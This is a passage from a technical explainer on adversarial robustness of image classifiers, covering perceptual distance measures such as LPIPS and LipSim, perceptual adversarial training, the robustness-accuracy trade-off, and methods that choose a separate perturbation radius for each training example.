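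SSIM still compares images position by position, so it handles movement poorly. Sharif and colleagues calculated a score of 0.36 for the horse and its slightly rotated copy. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it scored 0.77. A portrait and a copy with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95, so any SSIM cut-off that accepts the rotated horse would also accept the swapped face.

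SSIM contains information that ℓp norms lack. To make the CIFAR-10 images for their studies, Sharif and colleagues raised SSIM for one group of altered images and lowered it for the other, at the same ℓp distance. For ℓ2, this produced the gap between 89% and 57% accuracy. SSIM may be more useful as an extra condition on a set defined another way than as the whole definition.

### Distances learned by neural networks

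An image classifier turns pixels into features, first simple ones such as edges and later more complex patterns. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, compares two images by these features. The procedure passes each image through a network, takes the activations at several layers, and scales them so that the values at each position have length 1. It then divides each layer by the square root of its number of positions and joins everything into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

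d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The original LPIPS weights the features using human judgements, but *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) omits the weights because the distance works well without them. This makes an LPIPS ball an ordinary ℓ2 ball in feature space. In pixel space, its shape is irregular and differs from image to image, even though the radius is the same.

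To test this distance, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original image and an attacked one, for a second each with a short blank in between, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven attacks, each at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance of an attack, computed with the AlexNet classifier, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed it. Even LPIPS computed with an untrained network correlated better than ℓ2 distance. The results also cast doubt on the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, since people noticed changes of that size in 39% of pairs but reported a difference in only 4.1% of identical pairs.

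Sen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about network features. For the macaw, the median feature distance at which people noticed a change was 1.8 for scattered red pixels and 13.6 for an attack. By their measure of fit, features did worst of all the candidates and the ℓ3 norm did best. But they used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, and the attack targeted that same network, so a large shift in its features was likely. The 0.94 also makes LPIPS look better than it is, because averaging over each attack hides disagreements on individual images. LPIPS seems to be a good guide to how visible a type of attack is on average, but a less certain one for any single image.

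DreamSim, a newer learned distance, combines three large vision models tuned on human choices about which of two pictures is more like a third. Its training pictures differ in things like pose, perspective and the number of objects, so it measures how similar two pictures are in content. Two pictures can therefore have a small DreamSim distance and still differ visibly.

### Perceptual adversarial training, step by step

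Laidlaw and colleagues put the LPIPS ball into the usual min-max objective. The attack they use in training, Fast-LPA, works as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to the training image.
2. Compute a score, which is the classifier's output for the best wrong class minus its output for the right class, minus a penalty λ·max(0, d − ε). The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with the distance outside it.
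3. Find the gradient of the score and scale it to length 1.
4. Nudge the image slightly in that direction and measure how fast the LPIPS distance grows. If a nudge of length 0.1 adds 0.02, the rate is 0.2, and a step worth 0.5 in LPIPS needs a pixel length of 2.5.
5. Take the step. Repeat for ten steps in all, shrinking the step size and raising λ from 1 to 10.
6. Train the classifier on the resulting image with the original label.

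Step 6 has no projection because projecting onto an LPIPS ball is slow. The ball isn't convex, and no formula gives its nearest point. For evaluation, Laidlaw and colleagues project approximately, using either Newton's method or bisection. Newton's method estimates how far to move the image to bring the distance just under ε, and usually succeeds in two or three iterations. Bisection searches the straight line between the altered image and the original. When AlexNet computed the distance, the same classifier had 45.2% accuracy against one perceptual attack that used bisection, but 28.7% when the attack used Newton's method.

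Leaving out the projection lets training include perturbations beyond the stated LPIPS radius, so that radius only roughly describes what the model learned from. On CIFAR-10, training without projection at a radius of 0.5 gave 21.9% accuracy against four other types of attack combined. Adding the projection reduced this to 5.8%, about the same as training without it at a radius of 0.4.

Following an idea from Balaji and colleagues, the method also attacks only the images that the classifier already gets right, which amounts to a radius of zero for the rest. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked every image instead, combined accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to 74.5%.

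### Results on attacks not used in training

Laidlaw and colleagues tried two versions of perceptual training. One measures LPIPS with the features of the classifier being trained, so the perturbation sets change as it learns. The other uses a separate AlexNet. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The last column counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks.

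| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 attacks | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Worst of all four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| Perceptual, own features | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
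| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

Perceptual training with the classifier's own features did about as well as training on all four attacks, without using any of them and in a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, it reached 32.5% accuracy against five attacks combined, while the best model trained on a single type of attack, ℓ2, reached 12.3%. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 72.6% compared with 75.3% for the ℓ2 model.

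Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by comparing the attacks' distances under each measure. Attacks that are about equally visible can lie at very different ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distances, so a single ball must be very large to cover them all, but their LPIPS distances are similar.

Training on ℓ∞ attacks is still better when only ℓ∞ attacks matter, since it gave 49.0% accuracy against them and perceptual training gave about 30%. Part of perceptual training's gain against other attacks also comes from using larger changes. AlexNet-based training reached 64.5% accuracy against spatial attacks, compared with 53.9% for a model trained on those attacks, but doubling the spatially trained model's training radius raised its accuracy to 76.1%.

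Perceptual training transfers well to other attacks but gives almost no robustness across the LPIPS ball it was meant to cover. LPA, the full version of the training attack, tries five values of λ and projects at the end. At an AlexNet-based radius of 0.5, LPA reduced the accuracy of the two perceptually trained CIFAR-10 models to 2.1% and 9.8%, although the second had trained at twice that radius. On ImageNet-100, the highest accuracy under LPA was 2.4%.

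### Attacking the distance itself

LPIPS uses a neural network to measure distance, and small changes to an image can fool neural networks. LPIPS might therefore give a large distance to an image that looks unchanged, so that the set leaves it out. It might also give a small distance to an image that looks different, so that the set includes it with a label that may be wrong.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, measured how easily an attacker can manipulate such distances. They used each distance to choose which of two images was more like a reference image, and counted how often the choice matched people's. They then altered the reference image by at most 4/255 per pixel value to make the choices differ. NIGHTS, the dataset used to train DreamSim, compares images with similar content, and BAPPS compares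 distorted versions of small image patches. CLIP and DINO are large vision models whose features can be used to compute a distance.

| Source of the features | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO, adversarially tuned | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
| CLIP | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, adversarially tuned | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 20.3% |

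Random choice would score 50%, so the attack almost completely controls the untuned distances. These figures mostly concern the first problem, because a change of 4/255 is hard to see but shifts the features a lot.

In the visibility study by Laidlaw and colleagues, two perceptual attacks had the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, but people noticed the changes made by the weaker attack in 9% of pairs and those made by the stronger one, LPA, in 27%. A plausible explanation is that the stronger attack finds images whose appearance changes more than the features LPIPS compares. If so, training with a stronger attack would also add more visibly altered images to the training set.

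The first response was to train the distance adversarially. In *R-LPIPS* (2023), Ghazanfari and colleagues keep the AlexNet features fixed and use attacked images to train only the weights that LPIPS gives them. The new distance was more robust than LPIPS to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, but its robustness is not proven. They proposed using it for perceptual adversarial training but left that to future work.

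*LipSim* (2023), from the same group, does offer a proof. It learns from DreamSim, but its feature extractor is 1-Lipschitz, which means that

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂

so a change of length 0.5 in pixel space can't move the features by more than 0.5. From this one can calculate how much an ℓ2 change of a given size could alter any comparison. The guarantee deals with the first problem only. It keeps nearby images close together, but nothing in the inequality keeps visibly different images apart.

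Croce and colleagues object that both replies reduce agreement with people on clean images too much. They instead adversarially tune CLIP or DINO so that an attacked image's features stay near the original model's features for the clean image, and agreement with people on clean images goes up. Under attack, agreement improves greatly on NIGHTS, but on BAPPS the tuned distances still score far below chance. BAPPS more closely matches the small distortions in a perturbation set, so these distances aren't yet safe to use as the set's boundary. The tuning also relies on an ℓ∞ ball of radius 4/255, although learned distances were supposed to replace that norm.

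### Computing, projecting and proving

A measure can define a set well and still be impractical. The last column of the table concerns certified robustness.

| Measure | Computing it | Getting back into the set | Proving robustness over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, ℓ∞ | One pass over the pixels | Exact, by rescaling or clipping | Established methods |
| Rotation, translation | Transform the image | Clip three numbers | Must cover the angles and shifts between grid points |
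| Wasserstein | Solve a transport problem | Approximate, by iteration | Must cover every way of moving the brightness |
| Recolouring | Apply one function to all pixels | Clip the colours and penalise roughness | Must cover every allowed colour function |
| SSIM | Compare window by window | No simple formula | Must handle a ratio of pixel statistics in every window |
| LPIPS, DreamSim | Run one or more networks | Approximate and slow | Must bound the distance network as well as the classifier |
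| LipSim | Run one network | No simple formula | Bounds the distance under ℓ2 changes, not the classifier's answer |

The ℓp norms match human judgement worst in several of these tests, but they are the only measures with both an exact projection and well-developed proofs for general image changes. This largely explains why they remain the default. If the likely changes are known, such as a tilted camera or different lighting, a set with a few parameters is easier to search and to justify than a learned distance. LPIPS makes most sense when the changes are unknown and no proof is required, as long as the evaluation uses several separate attacks and doesn't assume that the LPIPS radius reliably reflects perceived similarity.

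## Why can a single radius for every example cost accuracy?

Training with a larger radius usually makes a network less accurate on unmodified images. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 in *SORA* (2026) for several fast training methods, which take one attack step per image, whereas PGD takes several. SORA is their own method, and N-FGSM and ATAS are older. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under ten-step PGD, apparently at the training radius.

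| Training radius | SORA, clean | SORA, attacked | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, attacked | ATAS, clean | ATAS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9 | 66.9 | 87.4 | 66.4 | 90.6 | 61.5 |
| 8/255 | 79.9 | 48.6 | 79.1 | 48.7 | 87.3 | 41.9 |
| 12/255 | 72.2 | 37.3 | 69.4 | 37.5 | 86.9 | 12.1 |
| 16/255 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 61.2 | 29.2 | 83.9 | 8.9 |

When the radius increases from 4/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy falls by 20 points with SORA and 26 with N-FGSM. It falls by only 7 with ATAS, but the network has little robustness at the two larger radii. The loss of clean accuracy therefore seems to come more from becoming robust over a large perturbation set than from training on altered images.

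Even at a radius of 8/255, adversarial training gives much lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. When Balaji and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, both ways, clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 55.1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

### Two parts of robust error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error (100% minus its robust accuracy) into two parts:

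robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to its decision boundary for an attack within the radius to change the answer. In the SORA results, as the radius increases from 4/255 to 16/255, natural error rises from 12% to 32% and boundary error rises from 21% to 41%.

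For a fixed classifier, a larger radius can only increase boundary error. Training can reduce this error by moving the decision boundary away from the data, but if the classes are too close together, some examples end up on the wrong side.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, use a two-point example, very similar to one by Zhang and colleagues, to show how much accuracy a single radius can lose. Suppose the data consist of two equally common inputs on a line, one of class A at 0 and one of class B at 0.20, and the radius is 0.25.

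| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A below 0.10, B above | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always A | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Minimising robust error selects the classifier that ignores its input.

Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES, which minimises the average over the training examples of

L(f(x), y) + β · max { KL(f(x), f(x′)) : x′ ∈ S(x) }

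The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The second compares the model's output on an altered image with its output on the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The weight β (often written 1/λ) sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy.

The second term doesn't use the label. Bai and colleagues point out that it therefore applies equally to images the model misclassifies, so it also stabilises wrong answers.

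TRADES still uses the same radius and the same β for every example. If one counts errors instead of losses in the two-point example, the TRADES objective is β for the accurate classifier and 0.5 for the constant one, so it favors the accurate classifier only when β is below 0.5. The usual value on CIFAR-10 is 6. Lowering β below 0.5 would fix the problem for these two points but would also weaken the penalty for instability on every other example.

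TRADES also gives less robustness to small perturbations and more to large ones than PGD training does. Teymourian and colleagues trained networks at radius 8/255 with TRADES and with ten-step PGD, then attacked them at other radii. At 3/255, the TRADES network had 69.1% accuracy and the PGD network had 70.5%. At 17/255, the TRADES network had 20.1% and the PGD network had 17.0%.

### Features that are too weak for the radius

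*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a different explanation, based on the features a classifier relies on. According to the summary in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026), the 2019 paper constructs a two-class problem that no linear classifier can solve with low error on both clean and attacked inputs.

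In a problem of this kind, the label might be +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, also +1 or −1, which matches the label 90% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but averaging all of them reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the label's sign about 99.9% of the time.

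| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ radius 0.01 | ℓ∞ radius 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature only | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At a radius of 0.06, the attacker can shift every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03 on average, so they point to the wrong class. The strong feature is too large to flip. A classifier that must be robust at this radius should therefore ignore the weak features, which lowers its clean accuracy by nearly ten points.

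However, a weak feature shifted in this way looks like one from an unmodified input of the other class. The radius is too large for these data because the perturbation set contains inputs whose most likely label has changed. At a radius of 0.01, the weak features are still the better choice.

Nakkiran later proved a more general bound for linear classifiers on one such problem, which Morris and colleagues give as

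robust error + (natural error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive γ. If γ were 0.5, for example, a classifier with 1% natural error would have at least 90% robust error. Nakkiran blamed the simplicity of linear classifiers and suggested that more complex ones could escape the bound.

### Four points that need different radii

One smaller radius could fix the problem in both the two-point example and the weak features. In another example by Chowdhury and Urner, no single radius works well. The data are four equally common points in a plane, and a point belongs to class B if its second coordinate is at least 1.

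| Point | Class | Distance to nearest point of the other class | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | A | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| (−1, 1.1) | B | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0.9) | A | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| (1, 2) | B | 1.1 | 0.55 |

Suppose every point gets a radius of 0.15. The balls around the two left-hand points cover heights from 0.75 to 1.05 and from 0.95 to 1.25 directly above and below the points. A classifier would have to answer both A and B where they overlap, between 0.95 and 1.05. Any common radius above 0.1 creates this conflict, so at least one left-hand point must count as an error.

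A common radius of 0.1 avoids the conflict but requires only a small margin on the right. A horizontal boundary at height 1 satisfies it at all four points, although it passes only 0.1 from the point (1, 0.9) and 1.0 from the other right-hand point. A boundary that stays at height 1 on the left and rises to 1.45 on the right would be 0.55 from both right-hand points. Both boundaries have zero robust error at a common radius of 0.1, so the training objective does not favor the better one.

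The last column of the table suggests a rule for choosing radii, the nearest-other-class radius:

εᵢ = c · (distance from xᵢ to the nearest training example with a different label)

If c is at most 1/2, balls around examples of different classes never overlap. When two examples with different labels are D apart, each is at most D from its nearest example of another class, so their radii add up to at most 2cD, which is no more than D.

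### How much room the data leave

When choosing a common radius, it helps to know how many examples it puts in this kind of conflict. Chowdhury and Urner measure this with the margin rate Φ(r), the probability that a random input lies within r of the Bayes classifier's boundary. The Bayes classifier has the lowest natural error possible for the data distribution. Where no data occur, they give each input the label of the closer class.

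For the four points, Φ(r) is 0 for radii up to 0.1, 1/2 for radii from 0.1 to 0.55, and 1 for larger radii. A distribution is strongly separable if Φ(r) is 0 for some positive radius, as it is here.

Their first theorem says what happens when the radius is small enough that Φ(r) is at most some tolerance t:

- The Bayes classifier's robust error is within t of the lowest possible robust error.
- A classifier with the lowest robust error has a natural error within t of the Bayes classifier's.
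- If every input has one certain label, the two classifiers disagree on at most a share t of the data.

The Bayes classifier's robust error exceeds its natural error by at most Φ(r), because only inputs near the boundary can add to the difference. The most robust classifier's robust error is no higher than the Bayes classifier's, and a classifier's natural error is never higher than its robust error. The most robust classifier's natural error therefore exceeds the Bayes classifier's by at most Φ(r).

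Going slightly over the safe radius can end this agreement, even for strongly separable data. Chowdhury and Urner prove that the optimal classifiers for natural and robust error may then disagree on half of the probability mass. With the two inputs at 0 and 0.20, the accurate classifier has no robust error at a radius of 0.10. At 0.11, the balls overlap and no classifier can have a robust error below 50%, so "always A" is among the best. An accurate classifier can still match it by moving its boundary close to one of the points, but minimising robust error no longer guarantees accuracy. Once the radius exceeds 0.20, "always A" has a lower robust error than any accurate classifier.

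The third guarantee also requires the labels to be certain. Suppose the inputs fill two distant rectangles, side by side. In both, class B is slightly more likely than class A in the upper half and slightly less likely in the lower half. The Bayes classifier separates top from bottom. A classifier that separates left from right can have lower robust error because its boundary doesn't pass through the data. The two classifiers have almost the same natural error, since both classes are almost equally likely everywhere, but they disagree on half of the inputs. Photographs that people find ambiguous could cause a milder version of this problem.

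### Targets without a common radius

Chowdhury and Urner propose an adaptive robust loss, in which the radius can differ from point to point. It counts an error at x if the classifier h gets x wrong, or if h changes its answer somewhere in the largest ball around x on which the Bayes classifier's answer is constant. The Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate classifier possible, has no boundary error under this definition, so its adaptive robust error equals its natural error.

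Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for photographs, so the version for real data uses the nearest-other-class radius instead. On the four points with c = 1/2, the horizontal boundary at height 1 has a loss of 25%, because the ball around (1, 0.9) extends to height 1.45 and crosses the boundary. The climbing boundary has zero loss.

They also used the balls to generate extra training data, drawing random points from each ball and giving them the original example's label. They prove that a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training point still learns the correct answers this way, given enough data, when labels are certain and c is 1/2. But the number of examples in the proof grows with 3^d, where d is the number of coordinates. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that factor alone has more than 1,400 digits. The result shows that the balls and accuracy are compatible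 in principle, but we can conclude little from it about existing datasets.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, reached a similar target independently. Their neighbourhood-preserving Bayes optimal classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever data occur and gives any other input the label of the nearest place where they do. The region in which an input x should keep its label is

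V(x) = { x′ : x′ is closer to x than to any place where the other class is at least as likely }

V(x), unlike a ball, extends further in directions that lead away from the other class. In the four-point example, the largest ball around (1, 2) that fits inside that point's region has radius 0.55, but the region also includes (1, 100).

Their classifier is accurate and robust throughout these regions for as large a share of the data as the Bayes classifier gets right. No classifier with that accuracy can have larger regions at every point, but one could have larger regions at some points. On the left of the four-point example, raising the boundary from 1.00 to 1.05 allows a larger region around the lower point but a smaller one around the upper point.

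Two methods approach this ideal as the training data grow. K-nearest neighbours takes a vote among the k closest training examples, and a kernel classifier gives closer examples more weight. For accuracy alone, k must grow without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, where n is the number of training examples. Robustness also requires k to grow faster than log n, because the vote must be correct across a whole region.

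This removes the trade-off in theory, but partly by assuming that inputs that never occur have the same label as the closest example. If a cat photograph is the closest image to a field of random noise, V(x) requires the classifier to label the noise a cat. That doesn't reduce accuracy on real data, but the label is still wrong.

### Do the balls overlap on real photographs?

A common radius of 8/255 causes conflicts on CIFAR-10 if its classes are too close together. Balaji and colleagues state that at common radii the balls around images of different classes overlap, so no classifier can keep its prediction constant within every ball. They give the example of a bird training image whose ball at 8/255 also contains pictures of a deer. A classifier that labels everything in that ball a bird would misclassify similar deer at test time.

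Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, came to the opposite conclusion by examining the images in the datasets. They report that real image datasets are separated and argue that robustness and accuracy need not conflict. According to Bai and colleagues, Yang and colleagues examined datasets from MNIST to Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and found that the separation was usually more than twice the attack radius. Twice the radius was 0.2 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. This threshold matters because two balls of the same radius can't overlap if their centres are more than twice that radius apart.

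These findings can both be true because they concern different images. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in labelled datasets. Balaji and colleagues didn't measure those distances, and the deer in their example is an altered image of a bird, which isn't in the training set. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are spread very thinly across 3,072 dimensions, so many unseen images could lie between the closest bird and deer.

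Balaji and colleagues also use a third kind of evidence, whether PGD can fool the current network, to decide whether a training image's radius is too large. This tests the network's own margin, which may be small because its decision boundary is in the wrong place.

Human ratings collected by Bartoldson and colleagues support a limited version of the overlap claim, since some balls of radius 8/255 contain images that people label differently from the original. But a network loses clean accuracy only by misclassifying unmodified images. If test images are as well separated from the training images of other classes as Yang and colleagues' conclusion suggests, few can fall inside the wrong ball, and overlap is a poor explanation for the 11 points of accuracy that ResNet-18 lost.

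If CIFAR-10 images of different classes are more than 16/255 apart, half the distance is more than 8/255, so the nearest-other-class rule with c = 1/2 would raise every image's radius above 8/255. Any argument for giving some images a radius smaller than 8/255 must therefore be based on true labels that change inside the ball, or on what networks can learn.

Other datasets may leave less room for perturbations. Teymourian and colleagues found that classes are closer together in PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, than in CIFAR-10. They list this as one reason robust training is harder on PathMNIST, along with finer textures and uneven class sizes.

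In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang and colleagues proposed another way to avoid the trade-off, which they attributed to the usual definition of robust error. A definition based on correctness could matter for the images that people relabelled, but it doesn't explain the errors on well-separated images.

### A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn

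When classes are separated, it is easy to write down a classifier that is accurate and robust on known images. For two classes, let an input's score be its distance to the nearest class B image minus its distance to the nearest class A image. Moving the input by ε changes each distance by at most ε, so the score changes by at most 2ε. If every class A image is more than 2ε from class B, each has a score above 2ε, and the score stays positive throughout the ball of radius ε around that image.

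Like LipSim's features, this score has a limit on how fast it can change as the input changes. Yang and colleagues prove that functions with such a limit around each input, called locally Lipschitz functions, could be both robust and accurate on benchmark datasets. They attribute the gap between theory and practice to training methods that either fail to make networks smooth enough or produce networks that generalise poorly. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved generalisation in their experiments.

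But the score above uses the images whose labels it's supposed to predict. A training method has to find a similarly good function without seeing the test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that this can be impossible even when ordinary learning is easy. For the family of problems in its theorem:

- Every problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- One learning method always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy.
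- Every learning method has less than 51% robust accuracy on average over the problems.

The easy solution uses one coordinate whose sign always gives the label. The robust solution takes the signs of other features, which small perturbations can't flip, and applies the correct labelling function to them. That function is hard to learn from the training data. The theorem concerns an artificial family of problems, and robust classifiers for photographs may be much easier to learn, but it shows that the existence of a robust classifier doesn't imply that training should find it.

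If Nakkiran is right that simplicity is to blame, flexible classifiers should give up less. Morris and colleagues prove a result of this kind for two classes when training may choose any classifier at all. They compare the region that the Bayes classifier assigns to one class with the region that the most robust classifier assigns to it at a common radius ε. Within any bounded part of the space, the furthest that a point of one region can lie from the other region is at most

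- C√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners
- Cε if the boundary is smooth

where C depends on the data distribution, the norm and the number of dimensions. Cutting the radius to a quarter therefore halves the first bound and quarters the second. An earlier bound by two of the three researchers was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 that expression is about 0.999, so it hardly shrinks at all.

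The new bounds limit how far the boundary moves, but they don't limit how many images are misclassified. They also assume that data occur everywhere, with one class becoming steadily more likely on each side of the boundary, whereas Yang and colleagues describe classes with gaps between them. For a finite dataset, the proof may need as many as 1/ε^(3d) examples, a number that has nearly 14,000 digits for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Like the nearest-neighbour results, the bounds show that a common radius needn't cause a large loss of accuracy in principle, but they don't predict the loss for a real network.

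Practical results also suggest that much of the accuracy lost at 8/255 comes from the limits of networks and training. In experiments by Balaji and colleagues, standard adversarial training at 8/255 gave 86.9% clean accuracy with WideResNet-32-10, compared with 83.2% with the smaller ResNet-18. The top network on RobustBench's leaderboard for that radius has 93.68% clean accuracy, only about a point below the leaderboard's ordinarily trained network. The two networks differ in more than their training objective, so this gap doesn't measure how much accuracy any one network would lose by becoming robust. Still, if overlapping classes forced errors on a tenth of CIFAR-10's unmodified images at 8/255, no network could reach 93.68% without giving up robustness on those images.

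That last possibility is real, since the top network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the attacked images. Choosing a smaller radius for some examples could preserve a network's clean accuracy by deliberately giving up robustness on those examples, even where a perfect classifier would have both.

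## How can a radius be chosen for each training example?

The ideal radius for a training image is slightly smaller than the smallest change that alters its true label. Nobody can measure that distance for 50,000 photographs, so most methods estimate a radius from the network they are training. They attack the image or check how confidently the network classifies it, then allow larger changes if the attack fails or the confidence is high.

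### Adjusting the radius after each attack

Instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), the method of Balaji and colleagues, stores a separate radius for every training image. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with WideResNet-32-10, training lasts 110 epochs, or passes through the data, and works like this:

1. For the first ten epochs, called the warm-up, every image has a radius of 8/255.
2. After that, the algorithm attacks each image with ten PGD steps at its stored radius plus 1.9/255. If the attack fails, this larger radius becomes the target.
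3. If the attack succeeds, the algorithm tries again at the stored radius. If this attack fails, the target is the stored radius. If it succeeds too, the target is the stored radius minus 1.9/255.
4. The new radius is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the target.
5. The algorithm attacks the image at the new radius and trains the network on the result. If the network gets the unmodified image wrong, it learns from that image instead.

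Without warm-up, the radii would shrink before the network had learned anything, because a new network's predictions are random and nearly every attack on it succeeds.

The table follows one image for three epochs after warm-up, with radii in steps of 1/255.

| Epoch | Stored radius | Attack at stored radius + 1.9 | Attack at stored radius | Target | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8.00 | Fails | Not needed | 9.90 | 8.19 |
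| 12 | 8.19 | Succeeds | Fails | 8.19 | 8.19 |
| 13 | 8.19 | Succeeds | Succeeds | 6.29 | 8.00 |

A radius can change by at most 0.19/255 per epoch, so one lucky attack has little effect. Over the 100 epochs after warm-up, a radius could grow from 8/255 to 27/255, while shrinking from 8/255 to zero would take 43 consecutive decreases. In practice, the average radius levelled off at about 11/255.

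This testing takes a lot of computation. An image may need three attacks per epoch, two to choose the radius and one for training, while ordinary adversarial training needs one.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent. PGD-1000 is a direct attack with 1,000 steps at 8/255. For the transferred attack, the researchers attacked a second network, trained the same way, and tested the resulting images on the first.

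| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | PGD-1000 | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | One radius | 83.20 | 42.36 | 59.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | IAAT | 87.26 | 41.16 | 59.87 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | One radius | 86.85 | 44.84 | 62.77 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | IAAT | 91.34 | 46.54 | 58.20 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | One radius | 59.58 | 25.49 | 38.10 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | IAAT | 68.80 | 24.36 | 35.18 |

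IAAT gains four or more points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100, while accuracy under direct attack changes by less than two points in either direction. The exact gain for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet is uncertain because two other tables in the same paper give 90.67% clean accuracy for what appears to be the same network, with identical results under direct attack.

Accuracy under transferred attacks falls by 4.6 points on that network. This drop is hard to interpret because the second network also changes with the training method, so the two rows use different attack images. The drop may occur only because images made against one IAAT network transfer better to another.

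Balaji and colleagues also trained networks at fixed radii from 1/255 to 8/255 and plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy. IAAT did better than the resulting curve, but the curve stops at 8/255, below IAAT's average radius.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the picture is less flattering. The baseline here trained at a single radius of 16/255, and each attack tried to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class. These are the results for ResNet-50, in per cent:

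| Test radius | Trained at 16/255 | IAAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 50.99 | 62.71 |
| 4/255 | 50.89 | 61.52 |
| 8/255 | 49.11 | 54.63 |
| 12/255 | 44.71 | 39.90 |
| 16/255 | 35.82 | 22.72 |

IAAT is better at small test radii and worse at large ones. Training at a smaller single radius would normally have the same effect, so this comparison can't show that using a different radius for each example caused the improvement.

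### Measuring the distance to the model's boundary

IAAT reaches a radius by small steps. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, measure one directly. Their method, max-margin adversarial training, uses the length of the shortest change that makes the model misclassify the image:

d(x, y) = min { ‖δ‖ : the model misclassifies x + δ }

This is the model's margin at x. Training tries to increase it up to a limit, d_max, by minimising

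Σ max(0, d_max − d(xᵢ, yᵢ)) + β · Σ L(xⱼ, yⱼ)

where the first sum covers the images that the model gets right and the second covers the ones it gets wrong. The second sum is an ordinary loss on unmodified images, so the method doesn't try to increase a margin that isn't there yet.

The margin is hard to optimise because the boundary moves whenever the weights change. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the point where the shortest successful change meets the boundary pushes the boundary away from the image, as long as the update is a suitable size.

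Finding that point exactly is intractable for a deep network. The algorithm runs PGD at the image's last stored radius, then searches along the straight line through the original and the attacked image for the place where the prediction flips. It searches back towards the original if the attack succeeded, and further out if the attack failed. The distance it finds becomes the new radius.

The two-pixel example from the start shows how the estimate can go wrong. The model's score is 5x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.4 and the example is (0.60, 0.95). PGD at a radius of 0.10 ends at (0.50, 1.00), a change of −0.10 in one pixel and +0.05 in the other. On the line between these two points, the score reaches zero at an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.086 from the example. The shortest change that brings the score to zero is 0.08, to the point (0.52, 1.00), which isn't on the line. A search along one direction can easily overestimate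 the margin, though it can never underestimate it.

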